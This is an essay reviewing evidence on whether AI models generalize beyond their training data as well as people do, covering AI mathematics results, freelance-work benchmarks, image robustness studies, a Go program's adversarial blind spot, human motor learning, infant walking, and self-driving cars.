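AI's most impressive results of 2026 came in mathematics, the field where models had trained most. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, when the previous record for a whole year was four. As late as August, *Q* (2026), a review of how much AI had accelerated discovery, found only three AI solutions to problems on several well-known lists that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these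 papers fully solve 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

Nobody knew the solutions to these problems, so the models can't have memorized them. This is generalization beyond the training data in the ordinary sense. A sceptic could still attribute the results to two advantages that have little to do with how well a model generalizes: the models trained on far more mathematics than anyone could read, and a computer can check many of their proofs.

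Roman Sauer's reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) supports part of the argument about wide reading. Sauer, a mathematician, describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a recent paper, and found that OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick was evidently in the model's training data, but recognizing that a known method fits a very different problem is still transfer. Most people missed that step in Gick and Holyoak's experiment with the general and the tumour.

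Some of the proofs seem to go beyond recombining known methods. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the 372 papers contain "clever new ideas". One of the papers concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether some procedure can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had hoped to settle this by using a certain kind of formula to define the whole numbers inside the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's proof doesn't need such a formula. A major result about the zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spaced, is closer to recombination. The paper introduces a new technique but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods work together.

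Checkable answers also help. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 9% of them, and a proof checker can find errors without a person having to read every failed attempt. For similar reasons, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems includes only those where a program can verify a proposed solution. But a checker can't produce a proof. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, far too little to find a long proof by trying possibilities blindly. Only 21% were counterexamples, which are often the easiest results to find by search. djbinder found a similar share, about a fifth, among AI solutions to the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter for human solutions over the previous decade.

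Checkable answers help explain why models improved so quickly in mathematics, but the models are still reasoning. Their wide reading is harder to rule out as an explanation for their success. A mathematician who knew as many methods as the model might solve as many problems or more, so the results don't show that models generalize better than people with the same knowledge.

These results weaken Sutskever's comparison of models to a student who drills for contests and then has a less successful career. Models first won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in mid-2025. About a year later, they were doing research that experts admired. Their contest skills may have transferred to research, or developers may have added research-like problems to the training. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, and outsiders don't know what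 the model trained on.

### Does success at paid work show transfer?

Paid work is useful evidence because a program usually can't check the results. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a success rate of 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

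A sixteenfold rise in about a year is hard to explain by checkable answers alone, and easier to explain by coverage, through the kind of expert training data that Patel describes. The index can't show whether a model learned a trade from such data or generalized from what it had learned about other trades.

GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that some abilities don't carry over very far. With its provider's adapter, it mastered the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, but it met the professional standard on only about a fifth of the freelance projects. In those projects, a client may care about details that aren't in the instructions.

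The human standard is also unusually demanding. Each project compares the model with a professional in that field, and no single freelancer could do all of the projects well. A model that succeeds at 41% of them probably beats what any individual could manage. A fairer test of transfer would teach a person and a model a trade that neither had practised, then compare how much instruction each needed before a client would accept the work.

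### A model that knows nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). The model couldn't have read the answer in its training data, but physicists know it today and could grade the attempt.

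Success would be very strong evidence that the model can go beyond its training data, though it would have existing ideas to build on. By 1911, mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had argued that gravity should bend light. The model would have to recognize that the two ideas were connected and then find the equations.

Failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than exists now, so the model might fail because it had too little data to become capable at all. The question would then again be one of sample efficiency. Later knowledge could also leak into the test. An old book may have a modern introduction, and a researcher who suggests thinking about curved space has given away much of the answer.

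Nearly everyone alive in 1911 would also have failed the test, so it sets a standard for exceptional scientists rather than for people in general. For a better comparison with people, researchers could use an easier test. They could give the same model a short manual for something invented later, such as a programming language, and count how many examples it needed before it could write working programs. They could then compare it with adults who had never programmed, though those adults would still know far more about the modern world than the model.

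## Do models fail in unfamiliar conditions because they learned shortcuts?

Learned shortcuts cause some of the failures of otherwise good models in unfamiliar conditions, and are a common explanation for them. But the best-known evidence that people cope better with such conditions came from tests on distorted images, and the best models now match or beat people on many of those tests.

### Hospital markings and elephant skin

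Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. If 90% of the scans from one hospital showed pneumonia and 10% of those from another did, a network could be right 90% of the time without using any information about the lungs, but the same rule wouldn't help it at a third hospital.

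The most famous example concerns texture. Researchers used software to give a picture of a cat the skin of an elephant. People called it a cat, while standard networks called it an elephant. Texture predicts the category well in ordinary photographs, so a network that only has to tell categories apart has little reason to learn an animal's overall shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual measure for such pictures:

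$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape} + \text{answers that match the texture}}.$$

If a network classifies 20 of 100 pictures by shape, 60 by texture and 20 as something else, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%, because answers that match neither cue don't count.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that this test skewed the results of both networks and people. The elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, which gave networks more texture to go on, and it often included bits of outline. People answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

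Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard convolutional network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Shuffling leaves the texture intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have kept most of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied on local shape, such as the outline of part of an object. The same type of network kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures after more modern training.

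So the older networks did use different information from people, but texture was probably the wrong description of it. Better training helped, which suggests that the weakness wasn't built into their design.

### People against networks on distorted images

In 2018 Geirhos and co-authors compared people with three convolutional networks on photographs from 16 categories. They distorted the photographs in twelve ways, such as adding noise, lowering the contrast or rotating them. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reports about 83,000 human trials. People did far better than the networks.

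Three years later, most of this advantage had gone. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, using 85,120 human trials. The best models beat people on 12 of the sets. People remained more robust on the other five: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images, and pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. These alterations remove fine surface detail or make it misleading, so the results fit the idea that networks depended too much on it.

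The errors also suggested that the networks had learned shortcuts. Networks with very different designs tended to fail on the same images, while people failed on different ones. The researchers suspected that networks trained on similar pictures learn the same shortcuts. Consistent with this, errors were more similar between two networks with different designs trained on the same pictures than between two networks with the same design trained on very different pictures.

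The people in this study saw each image for only a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that interrupted further processing. This made the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass, but it may have underestimated what people can do. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, varied the viewing time. They showed 3D models of objects either upright or turned at odd angles, and each viewer chose between two names:

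| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---:|---:|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

This is close to an ideal test of robustness, because people and the vision networks did almost equally well on upright objects. The researchers chose nearly half of the unusual poses because they fooled another network, which made the test harder for networks. But on the remaining poses, people were right nearly every time, compared with 82% for the best vision network. People took about two seconds on average when they had unlimited time, and they lost most of their advantage when they had only 40 milliseconds.

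Some of the networks' mistakes also seemed to come from relying on local detail. All of them mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, possibly because its legs looked like matchsticks. But Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people, so even in 2024 not every model had this weakness.

ObjectNet is weaker evidence of a human advantage. Its photographs show objects from varied viewpoints, at odd angles or partly hidden. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) found that models did 20–30% better when they saw only the object instead of the whole scene, so cluttered surroundings caused much of the difficulty. Even then, models did at least 15% worse than on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs they had trained on. But *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) listed human performance on ObjectNet as something still to be measured. Without that figure, the models' low scores don't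 show that people do better.

### Are robust models just more accurate models?

A model may do better on altered images simply because it is better at recognizing objects in general. Andreassen and colleagues found that accuracy after a shift usually rises in a straight line with ordinary accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same trend across many types of model, amounts of training data and training lengths. The trend held for everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife, but was weaker for some artificial distortions and for one collection of tissue images.

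Researchers therefore often look at effective robustness, which is how far a model is above the line:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{accuracy after the shift} - \text{the line's prediction}.$$

Suppose the line for one set of altered photographs is $1.2x - 40$, where $x$ is a model's ordinary accuracy in percent. Model A scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 58% on altered ones. The line predicts 56%, so A's effective robustness is 2 points. Model B scores 70% and 54%. The line predicts 44%, so B's effective robustness is 10 points. A is still the better choice for altered photographs, but B exceeds its predicted accuracy by more. If people scored 95% and 93%, their effective robustness would be 19 points.

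We would expect this line if models trained on similar data learned similar shortcuts. New methods would raise accuracy on both kinds of image, but models would still lose accuracy in much the same way, which would also explain why they so rarely rise above the line.

Changing the data seems to help more than changing the method. In a 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, the biggest gain in robustness came from training on 14 million to 940 million images instead of about one million. One method that learns without labels did unusually well on noisy and low-contrast images. But an ordinary network trained on the same kinds of altered images did just as well, which suggests that the gain came mostly from the variety of the images and that the method added little.

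The network's design mattered too, since transformers did better than convolutional networks trained on the same million images. The study didn't measure how far each model was from a line, so some of the gain from larger datasets may reflect higher ordinary accuracy.

### Are distorted images still unfamiliar?

If more data makes models robust, this may be because the data already contains the distortions used to test them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, and easily found pictures with the kinds of noise, blur, bad weather and compression that an older robustness test, ImageNet-C, adds to photographs. A model trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because it has seen many blurry pictures, and its score would then partly measure its exposure to such distortions.

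Li and colleagues therefore invented six stranger distortions. For example, they rebuilt a photograph from tiny pictures of other things, or drew hundreds of geometric shapes over it. They tested 19 people in a laboratory, with 11,400 trials, and gave them 2.5 seconds to look at each image. Each viewer chose from 16 categories, so guessing would give about 6%. The table compares them with EVA-G, the most accurate model the researchers list, and GPT-4o:

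| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Digital glitches | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 65.1% |
| Redrawn in vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% |
| Geometric shapes on top | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% |
| Patches of other pictures on top | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% |
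| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% |

Exposure matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned one model on these distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. But models that had probably never seen the distortions did as well as people or better, so exposure can't explain all the progress since 2018.

Some of the models' lead may come from a shortcut. At the highest intensity, the patches covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models recognized it from the visible background. For example, a model could guess "boat" because the picture shows water. A person could do the same, but this rule would fail for a boat photographed on a trailer.

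People have looked through fog, rain and dirty windows since infancy, so their good results on the older tests may also partly reflect practice. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that people have no finite, controlled set of training data, so it isn't clear what out-of-distribution would mean for them. They suggest ranking distortions by how much each reduces human accuracy. On the images from the 2021 study, models typically beat people when a distortion barely affected human accuracy, while people often beat models on heavily blurred images.

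This ranking makes it easier to compare different distortions, but it measures difficulty instead of familiarity. People may struggle with an image because its distortion is new to them or because too little of the object remains visible. A better way to keep prior exposure from affecting the comparison is to invent distortions that neither people nor models have seen, as Li and colleagues tried to do.

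### What do newer models still get wrong?

Silhouettes were one of the five kinds of image that people still recognized better than models did in 2021. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes, and 34 beat the human average of 71.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 76.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.8%. With so few images, many of the individual leads could be due to chance, and the human viewers had seen each silhouette only briefly. Still, silhouettes have no surface texture, so these models can recognize objects without it.

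Four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, also tended to fail on the same silhouettes as people. Their failures matched people's at least as consistently as one person's matched another's. Most of the other models fell short of that, although many were just as accurate.

Viewing time still affects whether people or models score higher. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 153 people and 20 models the same questions about ordinary, undistorted images. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 67% right, and 13 models did better. When they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked, they got 81% right, and only six models did better. Those six included GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. People couldn't zoom in, which hurt them on questions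 about tiny details.

The clearest remaining human advantage in recognizing images is in combining many small cues into a whole. In *GestaltBench* (2026), two people recognized 67% of 60 hidden targets, while Qwen3.7-Plus recognized 30%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28% and GPT-5.5 18%. The difference depended heavily on the type of picture. In the larger test, with seven people and twelve types of picture, people scored 89% on one type, compared with 18% for the best model, but 71% on another, where the best model scored 88%.

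Shortcuts don't obviously explain these failures. A model that can't find a hidden figure may be unable to combine the parts into a whole, without having learned any misleading rule. In that case, removing incidental cues from its training data wouldn't help much.

### A champion with a blind spot

The Go program KataGo plays far better than any person, but it badly misjudges a certain kind of position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found this weakness by training another program specifically to beat KataGo. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, then learned the strategy and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attacking program could win even when KataGo searched longer before each move, up to ten million steps.

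KataGo's developers tried to fix this by training it against the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original one.

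KataGo seems to have learned a way of judging positions that works in nearly all normal games, and those games didn't expose its flaw. In that sense the weakness resembles a shortcut. The repairs are more worrying than the original mistake, because the repaired programs learned to resist particular attacks without learning to resist the general method behind them. A person who understood why one attack worked would probably recognize many variations of it.

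The comparison is unfair to KataGo in one way, because its opponent could practise against a fixed copy of the program for as long as it needed, and nobody has searched for a human champion's blind spots so thoroughly. A champion who kept losing to the same trick would also start to look out for it, whereas KataGo does not adapt until its developers retrain it. Still, the case shows that a system can be highly skilled on average and still make simple mistakes in unusual situations.

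### Are illusions and biases human shortcuts?

By the usual definition, many human errors result from shortcuts. People judge whether a mark on a surface is a bump or a dent partly from its shading, assuming that light comes from above. This works well outdoors, but a crater can look like a hill in an upside-down photograph. People also judge how common a danger is by how easily they can think of examples. That is reasonable when the examples come from their own lives, but it leads them to overestimate how common plane crashes are, because crashes are rare but widely reported.

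People use backgrounds too, and Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognize an object faster in its usual surroundings. But removing those surroundings lowers people's accuracy much less than a network's, so people seem to use the background as a help and not as a substitute for seeing the object.

People can also correct a first impression. Someone who knows about the crater illusion may still see a hill, but can check where the light is coming from and give the right answer. People may have done something similar in the experiment with unusual poses, where they were often wrong after a glimpse but almost never after two seconds. The older vision networks had no chance to revise a first answer, but newer models that reason before answering do.

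Testing models on pictures chosen to fool them is as unfair as testing people only on optical illusions. A simple program that measured lengths and brightness would beat nearly everyone on the illusions, but that wouldn't show that it has better vision in general.

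## Does learning to move, drive or handle objects show a human advantage?

Patel and Byrnes both use driving to show how much faster people learn than machines, and Patel also cites robot arms. Sutskever is more cautious about physical skills because evolution may have given people a large head start in them. Experiments can remove some of that head start by changing how a person's movements affect what they see. People then have to learn something their ancestors never needed, and researchers can measure how far that learning carries over to new situations.

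### A cursor that goes the wrong way

Krakauer, Pine and colleagues (2000), in *Learning of Visuomotor Transformations for Vectorial Planning of Reaching Trajectories*, had people slide one hand across a tablet to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to a target. A shield hid the hand. For some people, the cursor moved 1.5 times as far as normal. For others, it moved at 30° to the hand's direction, so anyone who aimed straight at the target missed.

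People adapted quickly. They made 144 practice movements, one every 1.25 seconds, which takes three minutes. Those who practised with a single target ended up correcting for 89% of the change in distance or 81% of the change in direction. The researchers then hid the cursor and tested people on targets or arm positions they hadn't practised:

| Change learned with one target | New distance | New direction | New arm position |
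|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor moves farther | Carried over | Carried over | Carried over (only two people tested) |
| Cursor moves at an angle | Carried over | Mostly lost | Carried over |

The correction for the angle shrank steeply as the new target moved away from the practised direction. Practice in one direction also did little to speed up learning in another. People with eight targets improved about as much per visit to a target as people with one, so they needed about eight times as many movements. After practising in eight evenly spaced directions, people could correct fully in the directions between them, but after practising in just two of those directions, they made only about 83% of the correction at a target halfway between the two.

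People who practice with only one target can't tell whether the whole screen has rotated or something is wrong only in that direction. They also can't tell whether a change in distance applies everywhere, but they seem to assume that it does and that a change in direction applies only locally. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that the assumption about distance comes from ordinary reaching, where the speed of the hand rises steadily with distance in every direction.

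They also point out that simple neural networks partly generalize what they learn to unpractised directions, and that such models fit the human results reasonably well. On this task, at least, there is no sign that people generalize better than a simple network.

### Practising many rotations

People generalize more widely after varied practice. In *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning*, Braun, Aertsen and colleagues (2009) had one group make 800 movements while the cursor's rotation changed every eight movements, ranging from 90° one way to 90° the other. The possible rotations averaged zero, so a person who learned only the average would have learned no correction. Yet when the rotation stayed at 60°, this group adapted faster than people who had practised with a normal cursor. They also coped much better when the rotation switched to 60° the other way, which is usually difficult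 because the old correction interferes with the new one.

Another group experienced 60° rotations just as often, but mixed with changes that also stretched and skewed the cursor's movements. This group adapted more slowly than the rotation-only group, and its initial aim improved even more slowly than that of people with no varied practice. Remembering particular rotations therefore doesn't explain the benefit. The rotation-only group had apparently learned that every change was a rotation, so it only had to work out the angle. Lake and Baroni's network improved in a similar way by practising on many small languages.

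This kind of knowledge can also mislead people. In a three-dimensional version, people practised with rotations that were either all horizontal or all vertical. When they were given the other kind, they partly corrected in the direction they had practised, although there was no error in that direction.

Bond and Taylor (2017), in *Structural Learning in a Visuomotor Adaptation Task Is Explicitly Accessible*, found that the benefit of varied practice came entirely from deliberately aiming away from the target, with unconscious adjustment contributing little or nothing. According to *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, unconscious adjustment mostly affects targets near the practised one, although many studies have found small effects even for targets in the opposite direction.

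These findings suggest that people generalize a movement widely when they can work out what has changed and think about it. In Han and McClelland's experiment with invented chess rankings, people who had the whole ranking in mind also did better. Some of the human advantage in movement may therefore be an advantage in reasoning.

The benefit of varied practice also depends on the activity. *Structure learning in action*, a review of such research, describes people who wore several kinds of distorting lenses while either walking on a treadmill or doing a balancing task. Those who had walked did better on a later obstacle course than people who had worn only one kind of lens, but those who had balanced did not.

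### From crawling to walking

Learning to walk takes a lot of practice. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* reports that infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour of free play. At that rate, an infant active for six hours a day would take about 14,000 steps and fall about 100 times daily. Over five months, the infant would take about two million steps.

In *Learning to Move* (2008), the psychologist Karen Adolph describes what infants gain from such practice. Her experiments presented infants with adjustable slopes, gaps and narrow bridges. Infants with enough walking experience judged these obstacles well the first time they met them. They also found their own solutions, such as sliding down a slope backwards or leaning back against a wobbly handrail like a windsurfer.

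The infants even adjusted to sudden changes in their own bodies. Shoulder packs filled with lead reduced the steepest slope they could walk down by 4° or 5°. Experienced walkers who would try a 20° slope in light packs might try only a 16° slope in heavy ones. This is impressive generalization, because neither the slopes nor the packs were part of their everyday practice.

But very little of this caution carried over from crawling to walking. Infants who had just begun to walk refused to crawl down a 36° slope, then tried to walk down the same slope moments later. Nine-month-olds who were good at sitting avoided leaning across gaps that were too wide, but fell into such gaps when they crawled. Infants who moved sideways while holding a rail accurately judged how far they could reach across a gap in the rail, but stepped into 90-centimetre gaps in the floor.

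*The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) reports that experienced crawlers can tell a safe slope from a risky one to within 2°. New walkers of the same age stepped over the edge of a 50° slope in 75% of trials and over a 90-centimetre drop in half of them, and an experimenter caught them. When the researchers put new walkers on their hands and knees at the top of a steep slope, about half the time the infants stood up, walked over the edge and fell.

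Adolph found that infants had to learn their limits afresh in each new posture, and that this took just as long each time. Her explanation is that sitting, crawling and walking use different muscles, allow different amounts of sway and give a different view of the ground. Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected narrow transfer between skills with so little in common. Still, it is striking that infants who had learned that a slope was too steep did not apply this in a new posture, on the same slope in the same room.

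So a robot that has to relearn when it gets a different body is not failing at something infants do easily. Infants do have an advantage, because their mistakes do them little harm. New walkers fall 32 times an hour and experienced crawlers 17 times, but the difference disappears after allowing for how much more the walkers move. New walkers cover three times the distance and can see across the room.

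### How much practice does a driver need?

The usual comparison starts with how few hours of practice a person needs to learn to drive. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts this at about 20 hours for a teenager, and Byrnes uses 30 in his version. Whether these figures are right depends on what counts as learning to drive.

According to *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016), most beginners can steer, stop smoothly and stay in their lane reasonably well after about six hours of practice. Learning to judge what other drivers will do takes much longer, and nobody knows exactly how long. In the United States, the recommended amount of supervised practice is 50 hours, while the Australian state of Victoria requires 120. Once they drive alone, new drivers improve fastest during the first six months and 1,000 miles, and they continue to improve for years.

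Teenage drivers' crash rates show how much they still have to learn. MedlinePlus Magazine's *Keeping teens safe behind the wheel* describes a study of 90 teenagers, who were eight times as likely to have a crash or near miss in the first three months after getting a licence as in the three months before. NIH's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license* (2018) adds that learners with a permit had crash and near-miss rates similar to those of adults. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* reports that drivers aged 16 to 19 have just over three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and over.

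The increase seems to be partly a failure to transfer what teenagers learned with a parent in the car to driving alone. Simons-Morton and Ehsani note that a supervisor avoids difficult conditions and influences how the learner drives, which can hide weaknesses. Some of the increase also comes from teenagers choosing to drive less carefully than they know how to, which isn't a failure to generalize. In the NIH study, they were also four times as likely to accelerate rapidly, brake suddenly or turn hard after getting a licence.

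After 20 or 30 hours of practice, a person can start driving but isn't yet as safe as the average adult driver. A self-driving system has to be safe from its first day without a human driver, so comparing those hours with all the data used to develop it exaggerates the human advantage.

Patel also says that even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as training data, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Sixteen years with 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. Knoche reports that Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours, which is within Patel's range.

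The same calculation gives a much lower figure for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the same speed, that is about 9 million hours, or roughly 100 times the teenager's waking life. Knoche notes that Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which could bring its total closer to Patel's range.

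However, neither mileage measures how much data the system needed. Waymo's cars could already drive alone before they drove the first of those 271.3 million miles. Counting those miles as training would be like counting a taxi driver's 40 years of work as time spent learning to drive. The number of miles the system needed before it could drive alone would be a better measure, but it would still depend on how safe the company wanted the system to be before removing the driver.

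### Are driverless cars still worse drivers?

On the streets where Waymo operates, its cars now have far fewer serious crashes than people do. Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. It reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death, and 82% fewer crashes that cause any reported injury:

| Area | Miles without a driver (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human average |
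|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo publishes these figures, but its crash counts come from reports that American regulators require. The human figures come from police records, adjusted for unreported injuries and for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in a traffic-safety journal, describes an earlier version of the method. The adjustments are uncertain, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse a difference this large.

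The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. The reduction in rear-end crashes may be smaller because a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

A low crash rate doesn't necessarily mean good generalization, because a computer that never looks away could be safer than people even if it were worse at handling unfamiliar situations. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Simons-Morton and Ehsani think attention and self-control matter at least as much to safety as handling the car.

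The differences between cities are more relevant. If the system needed tens of millions of miles in each city, it should do much worse in Atlanta than in Phoenix, where it has driven more than ten times as far. Its injury rate is somewhat higher in Atlanta, but that rate is based on only about seven crashes, so the difference could easily be chance. Atlanta's streets also seem more dangerous, since the injury rate for human drivers is more than three times as high there as in Phoenix.

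This is some evidence that the system's skill carries over to new cities. But the figures leave out any mapping, test driving or simulation done before the cars drove alone in Atlanta, so they don't show how much local preparation the system needed. A person with a licence from Phoenix can rent a car in Atlanta and drive it without that preparation.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways and covers five urban areas in warm parts of the United States. Ordinary drivers can usually manage a mountain road or a ferry ramp on the first attempt, though probably less safely than their usual route. Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence that machines can drive more safely than people in places their developers have chosen, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar places.

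### Could any known method learn as a teenager does?

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's training data, because the teenager has earlier experience. But he doubts that any known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after 18 years of comparable experience. He argues that if one could, somebody would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

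He expected people to reply that the resulting system would be too big for a car's computer and that training it would cost too much, and he rejected both arguments. Knoche defended versions of both but conceded that some ideas are still missing.

Knoche's argument about size starts with Tesla's Hardware 4, a car computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. If each parameter takes up 4 bits, the largest network that could fit has

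$$\frac{16 \times 10^9 \times 8\ \text{bits}}{4\ \text{bits per parameter}} = 32\ \text{billion parameters}.$$

That leaves no room for anything else the computer has to store. If each of the brain's 150 trillion synapses counted as one parameter, the brain would be about 4,700 times larger than the network. Knoche argues that, as with language models, a smaller network needs more data, and that its size also limits how good it can become.

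Knoche doesn't claim to have shown that driving follows the same scaling formula as language models. Waymo's software also has to fit in a car, yet its cars crash less often than human drivers, which makes the size limit look less severe. A small network could still need much more training data than a large one, so network size may help explain the data gap even if it no longer prevents good driving.

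The limit doesn't really answer Byrnes's challenge, though. Researchers could let a much larger network drive a simulated car from a data centre, where memory would be less of a constraint. If it learned to drive in 30 simulated hours after suitable earlier experience, Byrnes would be wrong even if no car could carry the network. Knoche also acknowledges that a trained model can be much smaller than the system that produced it, so a company might be able to train a large model and put a compressed version in the car.

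Knoche gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, the agent that learned Atari games from two hours of play, would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. The system would need more than 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's car computer.

If the two years meant continuous driving, they would total about 17,500 hours. That is less than a fifth of a 16-year-old's waking life, but 350 times the 50 hours of practice recommended for American learners. The system would be able to do little besides drive, while a teenager can also cook, read and play football. Success would show that driving doesn't require a vast amount of data, but not that the system could turn general experience into a new skill as quickly as a teenager does, which was Byrnes's point.

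Knoche concedes that a lack of learned world models can't explain the gap here. Waymo and Tesla already train their driving systems inside simulators generated by such models. These companies have large amounts of data, world models and a strong financial reason to save on training, yet they haven't taken the route Byrnes describes, which makes his claim more plausible.

Nobody has tried very hard to build a system that learns each new skill quickly, perhaps partly for financial reasons. A taxi company needs one excellent driver that it can copy into thousands of cars, so it gains little from fast learning as long as it can afford to train one system slowly. Byrnes is probably right that no known method can do what he describes, but the absence of such a system is only moderate evidence for that, because companies have had limited reason to build one.

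### Does variety help robots too?

Infants walk along winding paths, stop often and step in every direction, even when nothing is in their way. Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018) used robots in *Variety Wins* to test whether this is useful practice or just clumsy walking, because they couldn't control how real infants practised.

Researchers recorded infants at play and turned the paths of 15 of them into an hour-long training course for simulated humanoid robots. Other robots trained on straight lines, circles or squares. An optimization program adjusted 25 settings of each robot's walk, rewarding speed and penalizing falls. The robots then played soccer in teams of 11, with each pair of teams playing 1,000 matches. Every team used the same kicking and teamwork software.

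The team trained on infants' paths consistently beat the others. A second tournament compared teams trained on the paths of different groups of infants, and the team trained on the most varied paths did best.

The settings show what went wrong with the uniform training. Robots that practised on straight lines could step up to 201 millimetres forward but only 36 sideways, while robots trained on infants' paths could step 78 forward and 123 sideways. Long forward strides work well on a straight line, but a soccer player constantly has to turn and sidestep. The straight-line robots had become good at a skill that was rewarded in training but not in the new task, like a network that learns a shortcut.

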